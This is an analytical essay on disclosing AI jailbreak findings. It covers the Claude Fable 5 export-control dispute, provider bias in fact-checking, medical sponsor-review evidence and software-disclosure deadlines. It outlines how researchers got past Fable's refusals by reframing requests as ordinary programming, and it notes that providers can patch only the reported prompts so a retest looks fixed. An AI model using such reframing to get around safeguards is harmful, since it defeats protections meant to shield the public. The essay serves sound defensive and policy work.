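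Anthropic said someone could get past the safeguards without reaching anything dangerous because its classifiers block more than clearly harmful requests. They also block ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and it made Fable's much wider than any earlier model's. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests within the margin but not to the harmful ones beyond it. By this account, Amazon's researchers had found a real gap, but it was in the part of the safeguards that blocked harmless work as a precaution.

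The comparison supports Anthropic's view of what the researchers obtained, but it is weaker evidence about what the same technique could obtain elsewhere. Fable and Mythos share a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws better than nearly all human experts, so an official could reasonably worry that a method that got past the safeguards on an easy task would also work on a hard one. *The Once and Future Fable 3* proposes an experiment to settle this. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not. They would try to exploit the flaw using Fable and the disputed technique, without being told where it was, while others tried with the weaker models. If the Fable group did better, the jailbreak would matter. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports no such experiment.

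Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's chief executive, Katie Moussouris, is the fullest outside description of Amazon's report. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. According to her, when Fable refused a request, the researchers rephrased it as ordinary programming work, and then completed several further steps by hand. She says they used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. She told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new flaws in real software and that the government had misread it.

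Moussouris's account of the facts matches Anthropic's, but two of her conclusions have not held up well. She wrote that the behaviour "is not a guardrail bypass", though she had told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to bypass the guardrails. Anthropic later called it a bypass, and a borderline case for safeguards that deliberately block some low-risk work. She also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, although the extra false alarms suggest she was right about the effect on defenders.

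Her review did not reassure the administration. People familiar with its thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted someone officials considered a "radical Democrat". The complaint did not answer her technical points, but it shows the weakness of letting one side choose the expert, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic could reject her opinion without addressing it.

Other security experts supported her. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues who signed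 had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence about what other models can do.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, was the most independent body to examine the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that the company had to make more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any rival's and still fall short of what the government wanted. But Anthropic was describing a test of its own safeguards, and the unnamed official was defending the government's decision, so CAISI's own test results would be better evidence than either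 account.

### Would company review have prevented it?

Acting before an independent test caused serious disruption. Customers lost access to Fable for more than two weeks. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost access to that model too, even though the reported jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. A test before the order could have shown whether the danger justified this disruption. If the danger was urgent, a short suspension during the test would still have been easier to defend than an open-ended order with no stated reasons.

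According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon notified Anthropic of the jailbreak claim before Jassy spoke to Bessent. Anthropic also told officials before the letter arrived that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same. A formal right to check the facts first would have given Anthropic another opportunity to make a case that officials had already heard and did not believe.

The main correction also did not depend on anything that only Anthropic knew, since anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could have given it the same code. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had already tried the technique on a Claude Opus model as well as on Fable and Mythos, so the report may have contained evidence that a weaker model could do the work. Amazon could have put that comparison at the top of the report, and CAISI could have repeated it with models from several companies.

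Anthropic had private knowledge about which requests Fable's classifiers were meant to block, and why. This mattered because a gap in the safety margin, which blocks harmless requests, is much less alarming than a gap in the protections against real attacks. But the company published its account of this case only on 30 June, when it had a strong incentive to say the gap was in the margin. If it had given CAISI a precise description of the margin before launch, officials could have compared Amazon's result with that description.

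A rule on pre-publication review would not have covered Amazon's report, because the report went to officials and was not published. Extending the rule to warnings sent to governments would be dangerous. If Amazon had found a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's full abilities, having to agree on the text with Anthropic first could have delayed the warning and given attackers more time to find the same method. Amazon could instead have sent one written report to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time. Anthropic could then have answered the actual claim, and the government's own testers could have judged the answer.

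## How a provider's interest can bias the record

For more than two weeks, Anthropic could not offer Claude Fable 5 because of one disputed jailbreak claim. A provider with that much to lose will check a draft closely and catch real mistakes, but it has much less reason to mention the mistakes that work in its favour.

### What a provider stands to gain or lose

A provider's most direct interest is in sales. FAR.AI wants governments to make its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of public contracts. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of that standard in tests by Timm and colleagues, so if governments adopted it, SpaceXAI and Google would have to improve their safeguards or lose public contracts. A government can also take a model off the market, as the Fable dispute showed.

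Liability gives a provider a reason to avoid receiving a claim at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's own record of its model's risks could later help someone sue it for negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. He and Gleave accept that either fear of liability or an overstretched safety team might explain the lack of a personal reply. They have firmer evidence that companies care about liability in general. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start.

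Publishing a result can also help a provider's reputation. A company whose model did well gains more from an honest outside test than from its own assurances, so Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if people trust FAR.AI's ranking. Every provider also needs to know about a jailbreak to fix it. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks on that model, a step Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to outside pressure. A provider is probably most tempted to hide a result when its model is weak and nobody else has noticed.

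### How review can change a report

The simplest way for a provider to bias the record is to delay publication. If the provider repairs a flaw while the evaluator waits, it can truthfully say on publication day that the attack no longer works. A month's delay could also leave the evaluator warning about an outdated model. FAR.AI tested four flagship models in the week of 29 June 2026, and by the week of 13 July it had newer models from three of the four companies to test.

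Pressure on wording is harder to see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. After weeks of argument, an evaluator may agree to replace "severe" with "notable". Small factual concessions can also change a report's conclusion when it depends on a threshold. An attack that works on 55 of 72 requests counts as universal under FAR.AI's rule, but it no longer does if the provider persuades the evaluator to count two of those successes as failures.

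An evaluator may also soften a report without being asked. Testing an unreleased model requires the provider's permission, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back may drop a harsh sentence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant access to private information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient evaluator. It is hard to know how often evaluators soften their findings, because nobody else sees what they delete before sharing a draft.

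### When accurate corrections make the count worse

Selective correction is the hardest of these methods to object to, because every correction can be right. For example, a provider could selectively correct the errors of FAR.AI's automated judges, which have a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent and a false negative rate of 23.6 per cent.

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 responses from a model, and 300 of them are real jailbreaks. A judge with those error rates catches about 229 of the 300 and misses 71. It also wrongly flags 16 of the 700 failed attacks, so the draft reports 245 jailbreaks, which is 55 too few. The provider proves that the 16 are mistakes and doesn't mention the 71 that the judge missed. The evaluator accepts every correction, and the published count falls to 229, which is 71 too few.

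The false positives had been cancelling out some of the misses. FAR.AI's hand-labelled sample of 600 responses has the same pattern. It contained 246 real jailbreaks, but the judges flagged only 196 responses. Removing the eight false positives would have lowered that count to 188.

One-sided correction does help if there are enough false positives. Before the correction, the error is the difference between the number of false positives and the number of misses. Afterwards, it is the number of misses alone. Removing the false positives therefore brings the count closer to the truth only if there are more than twice as many of them as misses. If *p* is the true share of responses that are jailbreaks, this means:

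0.023 × (1 − *p*) > 2 × 0.236 × *p*

This is true when *p* is below 0.023 ÷ 0.495, or about 4.6 per cent.

A robust model can fall below that line. If only 20 of the 1,000 responses are real jailbreaks, the judge flags about 38, more than half of them wrongly. The provider's corrections reduce the count to 15, which is much closer to 20. False positives can badly misrepresent a company with strong safeguards, which is a good argument for letting providers check facts. But letting them do so also makes a weak model look better than it is.

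An evaluator who wants a dramatic result can do the reverse and look for missed jailbreaks but leave false positives uncorrected. This makes the count more accurate for the weak model but less accurate for the robust one. With these error rates, the one-sided correction makes the count less accurate whenever the true rate is below about 16 per cent.

| Count of jailbreaks in 1,000 responses | Robust model | Weak model |
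|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 300 |
| Judge's original count | 38 | 245 |
| After the provider removes only false positives | 15 | 229 |
| After the evaluator adds only missed jailbreaks | 43 | 316 |
| After both corrections | 20 | 300 |

These averages assume that each side finds every error it looks for and never disputes a correct label. They also assume that the judge is equally reliable on every model and subject, which is doubtful. With FAR.AI's separate error rates, the provider's break-even point is 8.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.1 per cent for Grok 4.3. By subject, it is about 17 per cent for chemistry and 2 per cent for explosives. In cyber, the judges produced no false positives in the sample, so a provider would have none to remove. Sampling error alone could put the overall figure anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent.

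A true rate of 30 per cent is well above all of these, so the result for the weak model is fairly safe. The result for the robust model is less certain, because FAR.AI has not measured how often the judges miss jailbreaks on Claude or GPT. If the judges miss a larger share on those models, the provider's corrections help less often.

Finding the misses takes more work than finding the false positives. For the weak model, the provider can find the false positives by reading only the 245 flagged responses, but the 71 misses are scattered among the other 755. The evaluator could have people relabel a random sample of those 755, and about one in eleven should be a real jailbreak. If the error rates are already known, the evaluator could instead estimate the number of real jailbreaks from the judge's count. That count should equal 23 plus 0.741 times the number of real jailbreaks, so a count of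 245 implies about 300.

### Sponsors' rights over medical trials

Medicine has much more data on what happens when a company has rights over a report about its own product. Drug companies pay for many trials of their drugs, and a trial's *protocol*, the plan an ethics committee approves beforehand, often states who controls publication.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined publication rights in 44 protocols for industry-initiated clinical trials from 1994–95 (*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of the study). In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints. None of the resulting trial reports mentioned these terms, and the team found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

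A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), reached much the same result. It examined 647 protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 (86 per cent) the company could block a manuscript or at least review it. The wording was often so vague that the team had to count the two rights together. The published articles usually did not mention the agreements. In 25 cases the authors' statements suggested they had been free to publish, but 18 of the 25 protocols contained a restriction.

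Kasenda and colleagues could not tell whether companies used these rights to change what the articles reported. Researchers published 61 per cent of the trials with restrictions and 72 per cent of those without, but only 39 trials had no restrictions, so chance could easily explain the gap. Companies were also formally in charge of most of the restricted trials, while academics ran most of the others, and that difference alone might explain the gap.

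Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, separated the rights that Kasenda and colleagues had combined. They studied 42 Danish trials approved in 2012–13:

| The sponsor's right | Trials |
|---|---|
| Review the text before publication | 30 (71%) |
| Delay publication | 21 (50%) |
| Make comments that the researchers may ignore | 14 (33%) |
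| Make comments that the researchers must follow | 13 (31%) |

So even a contract that promises only "review" may let the company control the text. The sample is small and the trials are old, but the distinction between optional and binding comments is useful because it matches the difference between a fact-check and an approval.

Companies don't always use these rights. For *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (2018), Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues surveyed lead academic authors on industry-funded trials. Of the 80 who replied, 4 per cent reported a delay in publication and 11 per cent reported a disagreement with the company, according to Physician's Weekly (2018). Most found the collaboration beneficial. But the survey covered only people who had published their trials, so it would miss any trial that a sponsor had suppressed.

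Some companies have tried to suppress unfavourable findings. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* recounts how Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop the University of California at San Francisco from publishing a study that found its thyroid drug Synthroid no more effective than generic versions. The same article cites a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, in which 20 per cent had delayed a publication by over six months. Of those, 28 per cent, or roughly one in eighteen of everyone surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of unwanted results, in some cases censoring themselves.

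The best evidence on outcomes comes from comparing studies by who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely than others to report results favouring the sponsor's product. They were also 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions, although Cochrane rates the evidence for this figure as low quality. Standard checks of study methods did not explain the difference, and industry studies did better on one of them, concealing who had received which treatment.

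Cochrane also found that conclusions matched the results less often in industry-sponsored studies. This finding rests on only six papers, but it is the most relevant to pre-publication review, because a company that comments on a draft can influence the conclusion without changing the results.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in more recent trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry, compared with 85 of 106 with both industry and other funders. This doesn't prove that sponsors distorted anything, since companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that already look promising.

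### Funding a study and reviewing a stranger's

These numbers are a poor guide to how much a simple fact-check would distort a jailbreak report. A trial's sponsor may choose the question and the comparison treatment, own the data, and stop the trial early. Its employees may also help write the article. Kasenda and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the published articles had at least one company employee as an author. A provider that receives an outside researcher's draft has none of this control, so the bias should be smaller. The medical evidence applies much better to tests that a provider commissions, especially if the contract also lets it approve publication.

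A closer comparison is a company paying for a review of other people's research. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that three of the four reviews funded by the artificial sweetener industry reported favourable results, compared with one of 23 without industry funding. Four reviews are far too few for a reliable estimate. The comparison is also inexact because the companies paid the authors, and a provider doing a fact-check does not.

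Drug trials also suggest that even a right to remove only confidential information can be misused. When researchers obtained trial protocols, only 17 of the 34 for commercial trials were unredacted, compared with 34 of the 36 for non-commercial trials, Journal for Clinical Studies reported. Redactions were most common in the sections on patient outcomes, side effects and the sponsor's access to incoming data, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*. Gøtzsche, who worked on the study, saw no legitimate reason for them. An AI provider with a right to remove dangerous details could likewise claim that the success rate or the name of the failed filter was too sensitive to publish.

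A provider can change its safeguards overnight or close the tester's account, and then nobody outside the company can check the original result. This gives a provider more control over whether others can repeat a test than a drug company has, because a drug stays the same after a trial and another team can repeat the work.

A company or its allies can also put pressure on outside researchers without a contract or any right to review their work. Gornall (2009) reported in *Industry attack on academics* that after Gøtzsche's team published its findings on publication rights, a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers and formally accused them of scientific misconduct.

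### The interests of evaluators

Evaluators also have reasons to slant their reports. A security firm that sells protection for AI systems gains customers when models look easy to break. Cisco, for example, which published the tests of 15 models described earlier, sells a product called AI Defense. It has little commercial reason to search its data for false positives, though that doesn't make its results wrong.

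Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that some people publish flaws to get noticed, to retaliate against a company, or to force a quick repair. A screenshot that appears to show a famous new model giving forbidden help can spread widely before anyone checks whether the help was any good. Academics may have a similar incentive to publish, because their careers depend on it. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies without industry funding reported larger benefits from statins than industry-funded studies did. A company gains little from overestimating a drug's benefits in animals, because it will have to pay for the human trials.

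Even the research on sponsors' rights comes largely from people with a known position. Gøtzsche, who has called for an end to tight sponsor control, co-wrote the 2006 and 2021 studies of Danish protocols and the 2018 survey. The basic finding is more convincing because Kasenda's team, which did not include him, found a similar rate of restrictions.

Nonprofits that work with providers have the opposite problem from security firms, because they may lose access or income if they are too harsh. FAR.AI has mixed interests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that it tests unreleased models for "many frontier model developers". Whether or not the developers pay for this, the access is valuable to an organisation that studies safeguards. FAR.AI also publishes a leaderboard that ranks companies against a standard it wrote, so it benefits when the leaderboard attracts attention.

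The exaggerations in FAR.AI's publicity fit that second interest better than the first, because they made the gap between the companies look more dramatic, but haste could also explain them. FAR.AI reported finding hundreds of jailbreaks on models from Google and SpaceXAI despite its ties to developers, although a harsh result for one company is not evidence of how an evaluator treats another.

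## Advance notice and deadlines in software security

Makers of ordinary software, called *vendors* here, have the same reasons as AI providers to play down flaws in their products, and the researchers who find those flaws have the same reasons as jailbreak researchers to exaggerate them. The established compromise in software security is to tell the vendor first and give it a limited time to repair the flaw, but let the researcher or a neutral coordinator decide when to publish.

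### From report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher first sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks it, writes a fix (a *patch*) and releases it to users. The researcher then publishes the details. If a deadline passes without a patch, the researcher publishes anyway.

A researcher who can't reach the vendor, or doesn't trust it, can go through a coordinator. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988. It passes the report to the vendor, asks whether it is accurate, and helps develop and test a patch if necessary. It normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay publication by not replying. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows negotiation over the date, but the deadline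 applies whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's statement, even when the vendor rejects its assessment.

Of the five degrees of review, the vendor therefore gets notice, a chance to correct facts, a chance to reply and an embargo, but not approval.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives vendors longer but makes fewer exceptions. Its *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to release a patch, then gives users 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77.

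| Situation | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Patch arrives in time | Publishes at 45 days or on a negotiated date | Publishes 30 days after the patch |
| Vendor needs longer | May extend, especially if the repair requires changes to a standard or an operating system's core | May allow 14 more days if the vendor commits to a patch by then; publishes on day 120 |
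| Attackers already use the flaw | May publish sooner | Deadline falls to 7 days, with 3 days' grace |
| Vendor disputes the flaw or won't fix it | Publishes the vendor's statement with its own note | Publishes the details and its assessment of the vendor's response |

Project Zero rarely departs from these rules. Its explanation of the policy, which it has since updated, lists ten exceptions in 2,103 cases (Google Project Zero, 2019). The longest exception kept Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers, private for 216 days.

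The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) sets out requirements and recommendations for vendors that choose to practise vulnerability disclosure. According to a table of contents from the German standards body DIN, these include receiving and tracking reports, and the process continues through verification, repair, release and follow-up. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between receiving a report and disclosing the flaw. Both are guidance for vendors and give them no power over what a researcher publishes.

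### Announcing that a report exists

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly announces a vulnerability report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) explained that a patch often has to pass through several companies. For instance, a chip maker may repair its driver, but a phone stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the new driver in an update. With early notice, the manufacturer knows to ask for the new driver.

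CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* gives the opposite advice, telling researchers "Don't tease." In CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who knows that a particular feature of a product is flawed can often find the flaw. Project Zero names only the product, which gives an attacker less to go on. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure the trial put on vendors but worried that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products.

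The trial's public record shows that Google has missed deadlines too. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a table of every report, listed 46 reports from 2026 whose deadlines had passed by 3 November. Vendors had fixed 37 of the reported bugs within 90 days and three slightly late. Six were still open, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products. The table can't yet show whether early notice gets patches to users faster, because Project Zero does not know when 46 of the 57 fixes it lists first reached a user's device.

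An announcement like this would suit jailbreaks fairly well. Testers find universal jailbreaks so often that an attacker would learn almost nothing from news of another report. The announcement would still create a dated public record that the provider couldn't later deny or delay. Schneier's worry about severity still applies, especially after a government withdrew Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that may have been minor.

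### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Vendors took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some others. Vendors have mostly met Project Zero's deadlines. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published only 60 without a patch.

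Repairs also became faster. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, reported that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019, 54 days for 2020 and 52 for 2021. But Project Zero reported far fewer flaws in 2021 than in 2019, and its researchers choose their own targets, so part of the change may come from a different mix of products. Schoen warned that vendors may treat the team's reports as urgent because they know it will publish. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports with no deadline. Its deadlines may therefore speed up some repairs by delaying repairs of flaws that other people reported.

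These figures show that most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline. Because the figures have no comparison group, they can't show how long the same repairs would have taken without a deadline.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information site, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the public knew about them. Once a flaw was public, vendors were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study was observational, though, and researchers don't choose at random which flaws to make public.

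That choice greatly affects the data. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the team's data for 2001–03 and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. It attributed this to researchers tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixing those first. After adjusting for severity, it concluded that private reporting made patches take 35 per cent longer on average.

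That conclusion seems backwards. The post used a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which patches appear, so its positive coefficient for private reporting means patches appeared sooner. Severe flaws also have a positive coefficient, and the post itself says vendors fix those faster. If the post labels its variables correctly, its model contradicts the 2010 finding. The model fits the data too poorly to refute that finding, but it shows how much the answer depends on the adjustments.

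The Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability programme then owned by HP, had longer experience with deadlines. After reviewing nine years of its data, it cut its deadline from 180 days to 120 because vendors had learned to patch faster, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Microsoft objected that faster is not always better. The programme was judging its own policy, but it gave up some flexibility because of what it found, which makes its claim about vendors a little more credible.

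Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that when attack code was published before a patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average and organisations did not repair their systems any sooner. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reported a similar conclusion from work by Cyentia and the firm Kenna Security on 473 flaws that attackers had used. These studies provide little evidence about pressure on vendors, because they cover the organisations that install patches, which can't install a patch before it exists. They are still a good reason to keep the harmful details out of a report, even after a deadline has passed.

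The case for deadlines is therefore moderately strong. Vendors can usually meet them, and Google's experience without them was poor. The evidence that deadlines *cause* faster repairs is weaker than their supporters tend to suggest. But a deadline guarantees that the public eventually learns about the flaw, even if it doesn't make the vendor faster.

### Vendors and owners that went to court

A vendor that knows what a researcher plans to publish, and when, also has time to take legal action. In three well-known cases, a company or public agency went to court, with very different results.

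Michael Lynn, who worked for the security firm Internet Security Systems (ISS), found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. ISS told Cisco, which repaired the underlying flaw in April 2005. Both companies knew Lynn was due to speak at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 27 July. Shortly before the talk, they withdrew their support, and Cisco had staff cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway.

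Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the conference the same day, alleging misuse of trade secrets and breach of copyright. The next day, Lynn and the organisers agreed to a permanent injunction, a court order that stopped him from repeating or distributing the material. The lawsuit did not delay publication, because the audience had already heard the talk and copies of the slides spread online, but it did silence the person best able to explain them. The patch had been available for about three months, so Cisco could hardly argue that it needed more time to write it.

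In 2008, three MIT students planned to describe weaknesses they had found in the fare cards of Boston's transit authority, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), at the DEF CON conference on Sunday 10 August. They met MBTA representatives on the Monday before the talk. The MBTA sued on Friday, and on Saturday a federal judge ordered the students not to disclose anything that would help people avoid fares for ten days. The students cancelled the talk.

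The order failed to keep the material secret. Conference attendees already had the slides on a disc, and the MBTA put the students' confidential report into the public court record. On 19 August a second judge refused the MBTA's request to extend the order by five months. He doubted that the federal computer crime law the MBTA relied on covered a talk to an audience. The order had delayed publication for only ten days, but the conference had ended by then.

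**Volkswagen and the Megamos paper, 2013.** Researchers from Birmingham and Nijmegen broke Megamos Crypto, a chip-based system that stops a car from starting without the right key. They told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference. This was three times as much notice as Project Zero would have allowed, but a chip in a car is far harder to replace than software.

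Volkswagen, which used the chip in its cars, asked the High Court in London to stop publication. In June 2013 the court granted an interim injunction that blocked the paper's key technical content. The judge thought the researchers had probably learned the secret algorithm from software whose makers had obtained it improperly, and he gave more weight to the security of millions of cars than to academic freedom. The researchers had refused to publish a version without the algorithm. The paper appeared in August 2015, two years late, after they agreed to remove one sentence.

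Advance notice gave all three claimants the opportunity to act before publication, but they relied on laws on trade secrets, copyright, confidential information and computer crime, not on a right to review the work. An AI evaluator could face similar claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to draw out harmful answers breaks providers' usage policies, so a provider might argue breach of contract even without licence terms that forbid publishing tests. An evaluator with special access to an unreleased model would also hold confidential information, which would make them more vulnerable to legal claims than someone who used the public app.

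Three cases are too few to show how often notice leads to a lawsuit, and Project Zero's thousands of reports suggest that it rarely does. But most researchers don't have Google's lawyers. Even a brief court-ordered delay can damage a jailbreak claim more than most software research, because the provider may replace the tested model within weeks. An evaluator can reduce the risk by giving the provider the prompts it needs to fix the problem but not the draft conclusions, and by leaving a dated copy of the full report with a coordinator.

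### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A programmer can usually repair a software flaw by correcting the faulty code, which stops the attack. A jailbreak may exploit something more general, such as a model's willingness to continue a story, and the provider may only be able to make the attack less reliable. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks partly because it believes fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

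If Google is right, an embargo that lasts until the problem is fixed might never end. That makes a fixed date more important for jailbreaks than for software. CERT/CC's rule already prevents an endless embargo, since CERT/CC publishes with or without a patch.

A hosted model should also need less time than ordinary software, because users don't have to install anything. In the open-source web browsers that Schoen examined, developers took an average of 8.8 days to write a patch and make it public, then another 37.3 days to release it to users. Installation can add further delay. In the large organisation studied in *Speedrunning the Maze*, staff met a one-week regulatory deadline for urgent patches in only 32.4 per cent of cases. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can update every user at once, so Project Zero's extra 30 days would serve little purpose.

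Training and testing a new filter still takes time. Anthropic had its new Fable classifier in place in less than three weeks, under extraordinary pressure. One rushed repair is a poor basis for a general deadline, but it suggests that 90 days would be generous for a single filter. Advance notice doesn't help with models whose weights are public, because the provider can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

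Working details are more dangerous in a jailbreak report than in a report of a software flaw. Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because each report typically covers only one part of an attack and the rest takes skill and money to build. But a jailbreak may be a single sentence that anyone can paste into a chat window. The argument for publishing when the deadline passes therefore supports releasing the facts and the conclusion, but not the prompts.

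However, attackers may find a jailbreak independently during the embargo. Project Zero gives this as a main reason for deadlines. This reason applies even more strongly to a weakly protected model such as Grok 4.5, where random combinations of known techniques were enough to jailbreak it. If the method is already circulating on social media, an embargo protects the provider's reputation more than it protects the public.

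One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Software has the same problem when products share components, and CERT/CC often warns many vendors at once, including some whose products turn out to be unaffected. AI has less of this coordination. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not share reports with other groups by default. A researcher whose jailbreak affects five providers has to contact all five, often through forms that require different information.

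If a jailbreak works on several providers' models and only one provider knows, its repair leaves the others exposed, and announcing the fix could lead attackers to try the jailbreak on them. Telling all of them at once solves this but creates new risks. Project Zero usually shares reports only with the vendor responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider embargoes lead to leaks and slower patches. For a jailbreak that transfers easily, the sensible compromise is to tell every affected provider on the same day and give them all the same deadline, so that the slowest company does not decide when the public learns about the others' vulnerabilities.

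### When "fixed" covers only the reported prompts

During an embargo, the provider has the exact prompts that the evaluator will probably run again before publishing. The easiest fix is to block those prompts and close copies of them. If the provider does only that, the evaluator will see the prompts fail on the last day and report the problem as fixed, even though someone who rewords or translates the request may still get the dangerous answer.

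This can happen without any dishonesty, because engineers with a deadline naturally test their repair on the examples in front of them. Software vendors make the same mistake, and Google Project Zero recalls several occasions when a first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw. But once the technical details of a software flaw are published, outsiders can use them to check whether the patch works. They can't check the fix for a jailbreak this way if the evaluator keeps the prompts private.

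There is little public evidence on how often AI providers make narrow repairs. For example, Anthropic's success rate for its new Fable classifier does not cover variants of the reported technique, so the repair could be broad or narrow.

An evaluator can tell the difference with a retest if it plans the retest before sending the report. It first writes down the trick and the features that can change without altering it, such as the wording, the language, the fictional setting and the harmful request. It then uses this recipe to generate, say, 120 prompts and divides them at random into two sets of 60. It tests the first set and sends it to the provider with the report. It keeps the second set private and does not run it on the provider's model, because that would put the prompts in the provider's logs.

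Suppose that 48 of the 60 reported prompts work before the repair. The 60 private prompts were written with the same method, so about 48 of them would probably have worked too. After the repair, the evaluator runs both sets on the same day and on the same version of the model. If none of the reported prompts works but 45 of the private ones do, the provider has blocked the reported examples, but the method still works almost as well as before.

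The evaluator should also send harmless requests in the same style, because a provider could stop every private prompt by refusing all role-play or all questions about chemistry, which would make the product worse for everyone else. Some of the tests should come from a new account with ordinary public access, in case the provider has restricted only the evaluator's account.

| Result after the repair | Likely explanation | Accurate status |
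|---|---|---|
| Reported prompts fail; private ones still work | The provider blocked the examples | Reported prompts blocked; the method still works |
| Both sets fail; harmless requests get answers | The repair covers the recipe | No success in 60 new variants on the test date |
| Both sets fail; harmless requests fail too | The provider blocked a whole style or subject | Method blocked, along with legitimate uses |
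| Both sets fail on the old account but work on a new one | The provider restricted the evaluator | Not fixed for other users |

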